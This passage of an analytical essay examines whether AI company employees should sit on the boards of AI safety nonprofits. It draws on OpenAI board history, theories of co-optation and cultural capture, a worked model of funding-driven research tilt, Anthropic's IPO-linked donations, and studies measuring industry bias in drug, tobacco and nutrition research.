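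People in the field also often move between AI companies and organizations outside industry. Allan Dafoe founded GovAI before he went to DeepMind. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and later worked for the US government. A rule that covered past employment would have kept him off ARC's board. Even a rule limited to current employees would remove a large share of the trustees at some specialist charities. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, could lose half.

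But a board needs only a handful of people, and they don't all have to be technical experts. GovAI has filled four seats without a known company employee, and so have several groups that do technical work. A nonprofit can also get advice from company researchers without giving them a vote, as GovAI does by keeping Dafoe as an affiliate. The small size of the field is a good reason to stay in contact with company researchers, but it makes giving them a vote necessary only where no comparable candidate exists outside the companies, which is probably uncommon.

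### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

Safety-minded people have held seats on OpenAI's board for years, and some have explained why, so this reverse case makes it easier to examine whether board seats carry any influence. In March 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, Open Philanthropy announced a grant to it of $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director.

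OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the larger proposal. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant rested on the partnership, particularly the chance to shape OpenAI's approach to safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for high-quality basic research, close study of future policy problems, and alignment research where there was promising work to do. He could have done this as an adviser, but a large grant and a board seat presumably made OpenAI more willing to listen to him.

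OpenAI could also influence its funder. Open Philanthropy planned to ask each year whether the partnership had changed its own thinking or OpenAI's activities, and OpenAI staff reviewed the grant announcement before publication. Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties. Christiano and Dario Amodei, both OpenAI researchers at the time, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

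Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, thought OpenAI got the better of its deal with Open Philanthropy. He counted the $30 million grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must be getting something else, namely endorsement as a safety project. In 2017 it seemed reasonable to think the sum meant little, since OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion. But by OpenAI's own later account, it received only about $130 million in donations altogether, so the grant was a substantial part of its early funding. The grant may have bought real attention from OpenAI as well as lending it credibility.

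Little is known about what Karnofsky achieved with the seat. Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review at the end of the three years but does not appear to have published one. Defenders of the grant have said in online discussions that he kept safety and governance on the leadership's agenda, without identifying a decision he changed. Boards deliberate in private, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence either way.

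Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. In November 2023, four of the six directors, including Toner, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been consistently candid with the board, but did not cite a particular safety dispute. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats.

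The directors had a clear majority and full legal authority but still could not uphold their decision. Resource dependence theory offers a good explanation. OpenAI could replace four directors far more easily than it could replace its staff and Microsoft's money, so those who controlled the scarcer resources prevailed.

### Paul Christiano's seat at the OpenAI Foundation

Christiano's appointment in September 2026 gives a safety researcher a vote on the OpenAI Foundation's board and a seat on its Safety and Security Committee. Axios reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there.

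In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies might soon automate their own research, which could speed up progress so much that people permanently lose control of AI. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, but he joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

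Christiano also asked readers not to take his appointment as an endorsement, and wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. This answers part of Hoffman's objection to the 2017 grant, although a director cannot stop a company from benefiting from his reputation. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate".

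OpenAI's agreement with the Attorney General of California gives the committee considerable formal power. A commenter on the copy of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* posted to the discussion forum LessWrong quoted the agreement, which lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Other commenters doubted that the company would obey, or pointed out that much of the danger comes from training and using a model internally, before any release. No public evidence yet shows that Christiano has changed a particular decision.

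They also debated what he was giving up. One thought it made sense for some experts to advise companies and governments from within and speak less freely in public, while others stay independent. Another had looked for an independent writer with a similar technical outlook and found no close substitute. This is the other side of the small-field argument, since each expert who joins a company's board leaves fewer to comment freely from outside.

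So far, Christiano has not kept quiet since joining OpenAI's board. Some commenters thought he had softened his statement because he was becoming a director, though one of them still found it stark compared with his earlier writing. Two months later he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. This was higher than his earlier estimate, but the two may not describe exactly the same event, so he had not necessarily grown more worried. He also said of the AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." His remark shows that an OpenAI director can, at least in his first months, publicly call for an end to work that is central to OpenAI's business.

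Christiano says in the LessWrong discussion that he has no OpenAI shares, but his other job creates a conflict. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal therefore also covers evaluations of OpenAI's competitors, presumably because a bad result for Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI. This rule is strict, and the government loses his judgement on work he has done there under two administrations.

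### From company boards to nonprofit boards

Karnofsky and Toner were trying to influence an organisation that had far more staff than the groups they came from and soon had far more money. A company employee on a nonprofit's board usually comes from the larger and richer organisation. If influence follows resources, a Google DeepMind employee's vote on a small charity's board could count for more than Karnofsky's did at OpenAI. The limited success of safety-minded directors at OpenAI is therefore poor evidence that company directors would be either harmless or useless on nonprofit boards.

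The legal duties differ too. Christiano owes his duty of loyalty to the charity that controls OpenAI, and he sits on a committee that can stop a release. A Google DeepMind employee on the Cooperative AI Foundation's board owes that duty to the foundation, and the seat gives him no additional authority at DeepMind. Although the OpenAI cases can show what a safety researcher does with power inside a company, they cannot show that a company employee with a nonprofit seat will share the nonprofit's findings at work, or that anyone there will act on them.

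OpenAI is also an unusual company, because a charity controls it, and two episodes there are a thin basis for generalising about other developers.

Christiano's position offers a direct route from research to company decisions. He also sits on ARC's board, so he could take its theoretical work straight to the Safety and Security Committee. He has that route because he is a safety researcher who joined the board that controls a company. A nonprofit does not gain the same route by giving a company employee a seat on its own board. The OpenAI Foundation's announced recusal terms cover his government job but not his seat at ARC.

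## The case against company people on safety boards

Critics of company seats argue that a nonprofit with a company employee on its board will gradually shift toward research that suits the company, even if everyone involved is sincere. The staff know where the board member works, and the nonprofit has reasons to stay on good terms with that company. Proposals that could embarrass the company therefore face more doubt than others. Staff may delay such a proposal, narrow it, or never write it up, without anyone having to veto it.

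Critics argue that the benefits supporters describe are a large part of the problem, because a nonprofit that comes to rely on them has something to lose. The result is usually called capture, in which a body meant to serve the public comes to serve the industry it studies or oversees, whether or not anyone intends it. Company employees usually hold only one or two votes, but critics say most of the influence they worry about operates before anything reaches a vote.

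### Co-optation at the Tennessee Valley Authority

The sociologist Philip Selznick described this kind of influence in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership to head off threats to its stability or survival. He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US Congress created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. Many local interests distrusted the agency, but it won some of them over by running its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges. The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most say. Harcourt Morgan, one of the agency's three directors, came from the same circles and had been president of the University of Tennessee.

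The agency got its local support, but according to Selznick the farm interests also gained a say over policies well outside the farm programme. The agency took their side against other federal bodies, including one that helped poor farmers, and cut back its plans to keep the land around its reservoirs in public ownership. Its leaders kept calling the arrangement grassroots democracy.

Selznick called co-optation formal when outsiders get a visible role but little power, which mainly makes the organisation look legitimate. He called it informal when the organisation shares real power, often without saying so, with people who could hurt it. A company researcher's seat on a nonprofit's board could be either. She has one vote and whatever respect she earns if the nonprofit needs nothing from her employer. But if half the nonprofit's projects run on models her employer supplies free, the other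 directors have a reason to give her opinion more weight than the minutes will show.

The Tennessee Valley Authority of the 1930s is only one case, so it is limited evidence about AI safety nonprofits. Its enemies could have persuaded Congress to abolish it, and few AI safety nonprofits face a comparable threat from a company. Those that depend on one company for access or money come closest. Selznick also thought the bargain helped the agency survive and defend its electric power programme, which private utilities were fighting. A nonprofit could similarly treat a company gently on one subject to keep working on another, though whether that is worthwhile depends on which subject it gives up.

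### Cultural capture

Selznick's agency knew that it needed local allies, but influence can also work on people who need nothing from an industry and don't realize it is affecting them. The legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture in his work on financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, quote his account, in which regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from someone they regard as one of their own group, someone in their social network, or someone of higher status.

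All three could affect the board of an AI safety nonprofit. Suppose the directors are discussing a study of whether a company's managers could override its own safety rules, and a director who works at the company says the scenario is unrealistic. The other directors have known her for ten years, see her at conferences and know that she has trained models they have only read about. They may not have a good enough reason to discount her view.

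The social circles of AI safety nonprofits and AI companies overlap, at least in Anthropic's case. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for a San Francisco conference on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where money does the most good. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. The movement also supplies much of the staff and money of AI safety nonprofits. Transformer, a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that many of the groups monitoring Anthropic share a worldview with its employees.

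Cultural capture is hard to tell apart from learning. The director in the example may be right that the scenario is unrealistic, in which case listening to her saved the board money. A critic who calls this capture needs separate grounds for thinking the study was worth doing. Influence can also run the other way, since a company researcher who spends years on a nonprofit's board may take its concerns back to the company.

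A board seat gives a company employee authority over a nonprofit's chief executive that friendship alone does not. The chief executive can ignore a friend's opinion, but that is harder when the friend will vote on the chief executive's pay. Excluding company employees from boards would remove this authority, though the friendships would survive.

Critics make a similar point about money and the OpenAI Foundation, many of whose directors also sit on the board of the company it controls. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, on their position: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the foundation's board, which reduces this pressure in the role where it matters most.

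### Wei and colleagues' interviews on industry influence

Wei and colleagues give the most detailed list of ways AI companies could exert influence, but they studied government policy, so their findings apply to nonprofits only by analogy. They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, companies that persuade a regulator to adopt a good rule have not captured it, and neither has an industry that benefits from a regulator's own mistake.

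The researchers drew up a list of 15 mechanisms of influence from earlier research. In January and February 2024, the lead author, Kevin Wei, held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were in the United States, and the researchers did not approach anyone who currently worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed each interviewee a version of the list, asked what was missing, and then asked which mechanisms mattered most in AI policy.

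Agenda-setting, or steering a discussion towards some problems, measures or solutions and away from others, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence policymakers, came up in ten, and information management, in which companies choose what to reveal, came up in nine. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were currently important.

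These figures show what worried a small group of outside experts, not how much influence companies have, and showing people a list probably prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. None suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry as Kwak believed financial regulators had with banks, although seven worried about the status of technical experts and executives. Nonprofit researchers may be more susceptible to this kind of influence than officials, because they more often have the same training and former employers as people at the companies.

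The table applies the theories to the five points at which influence can enter research. The examples are hypothetical.

| Point | Co-optation | Cultural capture | Closest mechanism in Wei and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | The board prefers projects that the company will support | The company's view of which risks are serious comes to seem obvious | Agenda-setting |
| Method | Staff accept a weaker test in return for the company's help | Staff adopt the measures that admired company researchers use | Agenda-setting, through the choice of measures |
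| Access to data | Managers avoid a dispute that might cost them a supplier | Staff trust a friend's assurance and don't ask for the records | Information management |
| Publication | Managers delay a report to protect the relationship | Company colleagues seem the natural people to review a draft | Private regulator capture, in which auditors or standards bodies come to favour the industry |
| Public statement | The nonprofit stays neutral on a bill the company opposes | Its leaders hear the company's objections first and find them reasonable | Advocacy |

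These theories apply to board seats most clearly when a nonprofit chooses which questions to study, which is also where companies can have the most influence without telling anyone what to conclude. One interviewee complained that heavy attention to AI-generated text and images lets police, military and surveillance uses go ignored. This can happen without anyone publishing anything false. Another said that companies can support people whose existing convictions "happen to line up with theirs", which is easier than changing anyone's mind.

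### How a field can tilt when every researcher is honest

Philosophers of science have built models of that last possibility. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that industry funding can bias a whole research community without corrupting any one member of it. Their argument needs two conditions. Researchers must use a variety of methods, and the profession must reward success. The process then works as follows:

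1. Researchers choose different methods for their own honest reasons, and some of those methods tend to give results that industry likes.
2. Companies fund the researchers who already use the favourable methods.
3. The money lets those researchers run more studies and publish more.
4. The profession rewards them for it, so they win better posts and train more students, who learn the same methods.

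In their medical example, manufacturers of drugs for irregular heartbeat supported researchers who judged the drugs by whether they suppressed irregular beats. These researchers reasonably assumed that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. In 1989, a large trial that counted deaths found that two of the drugs were killing heart attack patients. The earlier researchers had not faked their results, but the suppression of irregular beats turned out to be a bad guide to survival.

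An equivalent in AI safety might be testing whether a model helps amateurs break into computer networks. Some teams give the model tools and hundreds of attempts, while others ask it a fixed set of questions once. Both approaches are defensible. The fixed questions are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they will reveal less of what the model can do. A director from an AI company could favour them for their low cost and repeatability and still shift the nonprofit's work towards reassuring results.

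*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models another tactic, called selective sharing. A company does no research of its own but passes on real results from independent scientists, choosing only the ones that suit it. Small studies sometimes point the wrong way by chance, so the company can usually find some to pass on. In the paper's simulations, policymakers can end up believing something false while the scientists converge on the truth.

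The two tactics reinforce each other. If companies first fund the scientists whose methods favour them, the literature will contain more results that the companies want to share. Weatherall and colleagues caution that modelling alone cannot establish that this happened in the tobacco industry's campaigns, and the same applies to AI. The models show that evidence can tilt in companies' favour without dishonesty. Evidence of how often this happens has to come from the studies that have measured bias in drug, tobacco and nutrition research.

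### A worked example with two testing methods

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how such a tilt builds up. Suppose many teams test AI models for a hazard that does exist. Half use a thorough method that detects it 80 per cent of the time, and half use a quick method that detects it 40 per cent of the time. Every team reports its findings honestly. After each round, each team that reported the hazard has a 30 per cent chance of losing its funding, while teams that found nothing keep theirs. New teams replace those that lost funding, and they use the two methods in the same proportions as the surviving teams.

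A thorough team loses its funding in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24 per cent of rounds, and a quick team in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 per cent. With 50 teams of each kind at the start, an average of 38 thorough teams and 44 quick ones survive the first round. The thorough method's share falls from 50 to about 46 per cent, and average detection falls from 60 to about 58.5 per cent. After *n* rounds, the thorough method's share is

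0.76ⁿ ÷ (0.76ⁿ + 0.88ⁿ).

After ten rounds that share is about 18.8 per cent, so average detection is 0.188 × 80 + 0.812 × 40, or about 47.5 per cent. After twenty rounds average detection is about 42 per cent, close to the minimum of 40.

Someone who only counted reports would see the hazard less and less often and might conclude that AI had become safer. A company that wanted to share reassuring studies would also have more of them, about 52 in every hundred studies instead of 40.

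The argument depends on the 0.3, which would require a board to cut off three in ten of the teams that report a hazard. A single company director can't normally bring that about, because she has one vote and boards tend to approve whole budgets. If she objects to three in ten of these teams and the board agrees with her a fifth of the time, the probability drops to 0.06, and detection after ten rounds is still about 57.5 per cent. She could have more effect if the chief executive learned to anticipate her objections. A company that supplied most of a nonprofit's money or models could reach 0.3 without a director on the board.

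The calculation also leaves out any penalty for missing the hazard. If a team that missed it lost its funding with the same probability of 0.3, both kinds of team would lose funding equally often and the mix would never change. Ordinary science has such penalties, because a rival may find what a careless team overlooked. They work less well for dangers that will appear only in future AI systems, because a mistake may take years to discover. However, if each round is a yearly grant, ten rounds is longer than many of these nonprofits have existed, and researchers might notice the drift and correct it.

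Holman and Bruner find that independent funding can make the bias from industry funding worse unless it comes with further restrictions. In a system that rewards merit, independent funders look for researchers with strong records, and industry money has already helped some researchers build theirs. A foundation that wants to counter the bias would have to consider which methods it supports as well as who has published most.

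### Anthropic's wealth and the hope of future gifts

Funding can also affect a nonprofit before it arrives. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and much of the resulting wealth is supposed to go to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the main sources. The values differ partly because the share price moved between $83 and more than $111 in the first days of trading.

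| Source | Estimated value | When charities might receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledges to give away 80 per cent of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | The founders may have to wait up to a year before selling, and have not settled recipients |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5 per cent of the company | About $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |

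AI safety nonprofits will receive only part of this money. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes charities in fields from global poverty to animal welfare preparing for it. Even a small share could be very large for AI safety nonprofits. One per cent of the founders' pledges would be $1.1 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

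Critics fear that nonprofits will avoid offending people who might soon fund them. Transformer quotes a forum user who expected donors from the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and to favour charities that suit their interests. The founders' pledges are also not legally binding, and Anthropic's filing for the share sale calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. That could make nonprofits more cautious than a signed grant would, because a donor who has promised nothing to a particular charity can drop it without giving a reason.

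Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, has acknowledged part of the difficulty. The February 2026 version recommends that large AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer reports that Karnofsky then wrote that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do these reviews. A reviewer that accepted and kept Anthropic shares would have a financial interest. One that only hoped for a donation might satisfy the rule but would still face some of the same pressure.

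Defenders reply that the donors are individuals who will disagree with one another and with their employer. About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. There is some evidence from a competitor that AI workers don't give as a bloc, since OpenAI employees' political donations went against their leadership's side (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*). In the LessWrong discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, someone who appears to work at Anthropic wrote that neither pay nor pledged donations would be a reason to stay or keep quiet.

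This reply is more convincing for ordinary employees than for the founders. The founders are the seven largest prospective donors, and according to Stokel-Walker they keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, so a nonprofit that angers the people who control Anthropic also angers those donors. The company also contributes to employees' giving, adding three shares for every one that longer-serving staff pledge and one for every one that newer staff pledge. Canelakes reports estimates that about $53 billion of the $76 billion in that programme would come from Anthropic, though employees presumably choose where it goes.

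Political donations by Anthropic employees are consistent with either side's account. By March 2026 the employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians who support AI safety rules, and Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that backs two of them. The employees may have been following their employer or their own convictions. People who join Anthropic because they worry about AI would probably have supported those politicians anyway.

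Some people close to the company want it to be criticised. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes a protest by more than 100 people outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, was a researcher who had left Anthropic in September over safety concerns. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed."

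Some people have spoken out despite the prospect of gifts, including some who might have benefited. But people who decided not to speak are much harder to find. Coxon and Adler were also speaking for themselves, and the head of a nonprofit with 40 salaries to pay might be more careful. Most of the money can't move yet, so any caution so far would have to come only from expecting it. Nobody appears to have compared what nonprofits said about Anthropic before and after the pledges.

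Donors' choice of charities may matter more than charities' silence. Transformer expects donors to favour groups whose tests feed into Anthropic's safety policy, along with technical research and moderate policy work. It thinks PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing research group, are unlikely to get much. It also doubts that groups openly lobbying against regulation would benefit. The donors could be entirely sincere. They joined Anthropic because they thought building advanced AI carefully was better than not building it, and they would naturally fund people who agree. This closely resembles the process in Holman and Bruner's model, with charities in place of research teams.

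Nonprofits that Anthropic's donors pass over have few other large funders to turn to, though defenders see the option of applying elsewhere as the main protection. Transformer notes that Coefficient Giving has admitted to holding a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots. Dustin Moskovitz, who founded Coefficient with his wife, Cari Tuna, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard cites a spokesperson as saying that the couple moved their shares to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's US branch, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone doesn't show this, since Coefficient could also have turned her down because it disagrees with her strategy.

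Removing company employees from boards would do little about any of this. None of the nine organisations surveyed earlier has a known Anthropic employee as a director, yet all of them could still hope for Anthropic money. Boards can, however, decide which gifts to accept. METR refuses donations from AI company executives, while the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from frontier AI companies' employees when Transformer looked in March 2026. An Anthropic employee on one of those three boards could end up voting on whether the organisation may take money from her and her colleagues.

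## How far industry money and personal ties shift research findings

Research is more likely to favour a company that paid for it or has personal ties to its authors. In the largest review of the evidence, company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices had favourable results about 27 per cent more often than other studies. The gap is far wider in research on passive smoking and less certain in nutrition. These findings test the underlying claim that an industry tie can change what researchers report, but they concern funding and authors' ties, so they can't settle the dispute over company directors on nonprofit boards.

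### Personal ties among drug trial investigators

A director's tie to an AI company most resembles a researcher's personal tie to a drug company, such as a consulting fee, a job or shares. Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, measured how often trials with such ties had positive results. They randomly sampled trials published in major clinical journals in 2013 and kept 195 that tested whether a particular drug worked. For each trial, they looked for ties between the drug's manufacturer and the first and last authors, who usually make the main decisions. They counted a trial as positive if it supported its main hypothesis about the drug.

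At least one of these authors had a tie in 132 trials, of which 103 (78 per cent) were positive. Of the 63 trials without a tie, 33 (52 per cent) were positive. Researchers express such a difference in one of two ways:

- A risk ratio divides one percentage by the other. Here it is 78 ÷ 52, or about 1.5, so positive results were one and a half times as common in trials with ties.
- An odds ratio compares the number of positive trials for each negative one. That was 103 ÷ 29, or about 3.6, with ties and 33 ÷ 30, or 1.1, without them, which makes the odds ratio about 3.2.

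On both measures, 1 means no difference. The odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio, and the gap is large when the outcome is common. Reading the odds ratio of 3.2 as "three times as likely" would badly overstate the difference.

After Ahn and colleagues adjusted for whether industry had funded the trial, personal ties were still associated with positive results, with an odds ratio of 3.57 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7). The interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data, and because it excludes 1, the association is statistically significant. This supports critics of company seats, because a director may work for a company that gives the nonprofit no money.

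The evidence on personal ties is much thinner when the company isn't paying for the study. Among trials without industry funding, the odds ratio for authors' declared ties was 2.53, with an interval from 0.42 to 15. Those trials alone can't show whether such ties matter. Ahn and colleagues also treated a travel payment the same as a job at the manufacturer, so their result can't show which kinds of tie matter most.

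The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Financial ties between researchers and the pharmaceutical industry* quotes another objection, from Jacintha Sivarajah of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, a trade body for drug companies. She pointed out that 43 per cent of the investigators worked in the United States, and said that companies in Britain pay hospitals and universities to run trials, rather than individuals. Ahn and colleagues adjusted for the first author's country and other features of the trials, and the odds ratio barely changed (3.37). American authors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but this doesn't show that the pattern holds in Britain.

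The search found that 34 of the 397 investigators had ties they had not declared in the paper, despite having the opportunity.

### Company funding of drug and device studies

Researchers have studied funding far more than personal ties. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to have favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable overall conclusions. At the first ratio, if 60 of every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

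Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results, low for conclusions and very low for harms. Only four papers had data on harms, and their combined risk ratio of 1.37 had an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship might make reports of side effects more reassuring, less reassuring or neither. This gap is important for anyone applying the review to AI safety, where much of the research is about harm.

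Newer studies mostly show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded entirely by industry (92 per cent), compared with 85 of 106 funded partly by industry (80 per cent). The odds ratio was 2.9, but the risk ratio works out at only about 1.15. Both groups received industry money, which may have narrowed the gap. Trials also tend to become well known because a treatment worked, so the most cited ones are not typical.

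*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* likewise found positive main results in 85 per cent of industry-funded trials and 67 per cent of the others. But *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2026 review of 178 trials in hand surgery, found no relationship between authors' conflicts and results that favoured the funder. An average across medicine can therefore be a poor guide to one specialty, and presumably a worse guide to a field outside medicine.

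### Reviews of passive smoking

The most extreme figure comes from tobacco. In 1998, Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking to find out what distinguished the reviews that called it harmless. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* reports that the odds of reaching that conclusion were 88.4 times as high for reviews with ties to the tobacco industry (confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). No other factor they examined, including peer review, topic and year of publication, was clearly associated with the conclusion.

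Bero's chapter describes this result as "about 90 times more likely", which treats odds as if they were probabilities. If 10 per cent of the reviews without industry ties had called passive smoking harmless, an odds ratio of 88 would imply that about 91 per cent of the reviews with ties had done so, which is nine times the share. A reader could still guess most reviews' conclusions from whether they had industry ties.

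Bero also concludes that industry ties influenced the reviews independently of their quality. The support for this is weaker than it looks. The odds ratio for quality had an interval from below 0.1 to 67.5, so the analysis can't rule out that quality mattered a great deal.

Tobacco companies also ran a deliberate campaign. Internal documents made public through lawsuits show that lawyers chose which projects to fund. Notes from a 1988 industry meeting describe a plan to set up teams of scientists around the world "to keep the controversy alive". Nobody has produced comparable evidence about AI companies and safety nonprofits. The odds ratio of 88 therefore shows how far an organised campaign can skew the conclusions of a set of reviews, and it would be a mistake to expect a similar effect from one employee on a board.

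Research that includes tobacco-funded studies is not always misleading. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, another Cochrane review, reached the same conclusions with and without the studies that had tobacco or vaping industry funding. Those studies may still have been biased, because a few skewed studies may have little effect on a large pool.

### Research on drinks and other foods

Nutrition research has one striking early study and a less conclusive later review. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) covered 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. To keep their expectations about industry from biasing the results, two of the researchers classified the conclusions without knowing who had funded the articles, and a third classified the sponsors without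 knowing the conclusions.

*Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) reports that only 111 of the articles declared any funding source. The main comparison was between 24 articles with only industry funding and 52 with no industry funding. The odds ratio for a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion was 7.61 for the industry-funded articles, with a confidence interval of 1.27 to 45.73, so the data fit anything from a slight difference to a very large one. Among studies that gave people a drink and measured its effects, none of the 16 with only industry funding had an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the other 19.

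*Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016), by Chartres and colleagues, pooled eight reports covering 340 studies. Industry-sponsored studies had favourable conclusions more often, with a risk ratio of 1.31, but the confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.72 just includes 1, so the review did not establish a difference. The estimate is almost the same as Cochrane's 1.34 for drugs, though, so the more likely explanation is that there were too few nutrition studies to give a precise answer.

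The same review found less evidence of industry influence on the results themselves. Two reports looked at whether industry-funded studies produced more statistically significant findings, and neither found that they did. However, a third found that industry-funded studies of soft drinks reported smaller effects on weight and energy intake.

Later nutrition research gives very different figures depending on what it compares. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis by Rao in which industry-funded studies reported only 3.2 per cent more positive findings, mostly because of research on grains. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found that three of four reviews funded by sweetener makers had results favourable to artificially sweetened drinks, against one of 23 reviews without industry funding.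 That is a risk ratio of 17.25, but it is based on only four industry-funded reviews.

The last column of the table puts the main figures on one scale by showing how many of every 100 studies with industry funding or ties would favour the company if 50 of every 100 without them did. The true baseline varies by field, so the column is only an aid to comparing the ratios.

| Source | Comparison | Ratio (95 per cent interval) | Favourable per 100, if 50 without the funding or tie |
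|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane, results | Company-sponsored and other drug and device studies | Risk ratio 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 64 (59 to 69) |
| Cochrane, conclusions | The same | Risk ratio 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 67 (60 to 76) |
| Ahn and colleagues | Drug trials with and without an investigator's personal tie | Odds ratio 3.57 (1.7 to 7.7) | 78 (63 to 89) |
| Barnes and Bero | Passive smoking reviews with and without tobacco industry ties | Odds ratio 88.4 (16.4 to 476.5) | 99 (94 to nearly 100) |
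| Lesser and colleagues | Drinks articles with only industry funding and with none, leaving out neutral ones | Odds ratio 7.61 (1.27 to 45.73) | 88 (56 to 98) |
| Chartres and colleagues | Industry-sponsored and other nutrition studies | Risk ratio 1.31 (0.99 to 1.72) | 66 (just under 50 to 86) |

### How bias arises without fraud

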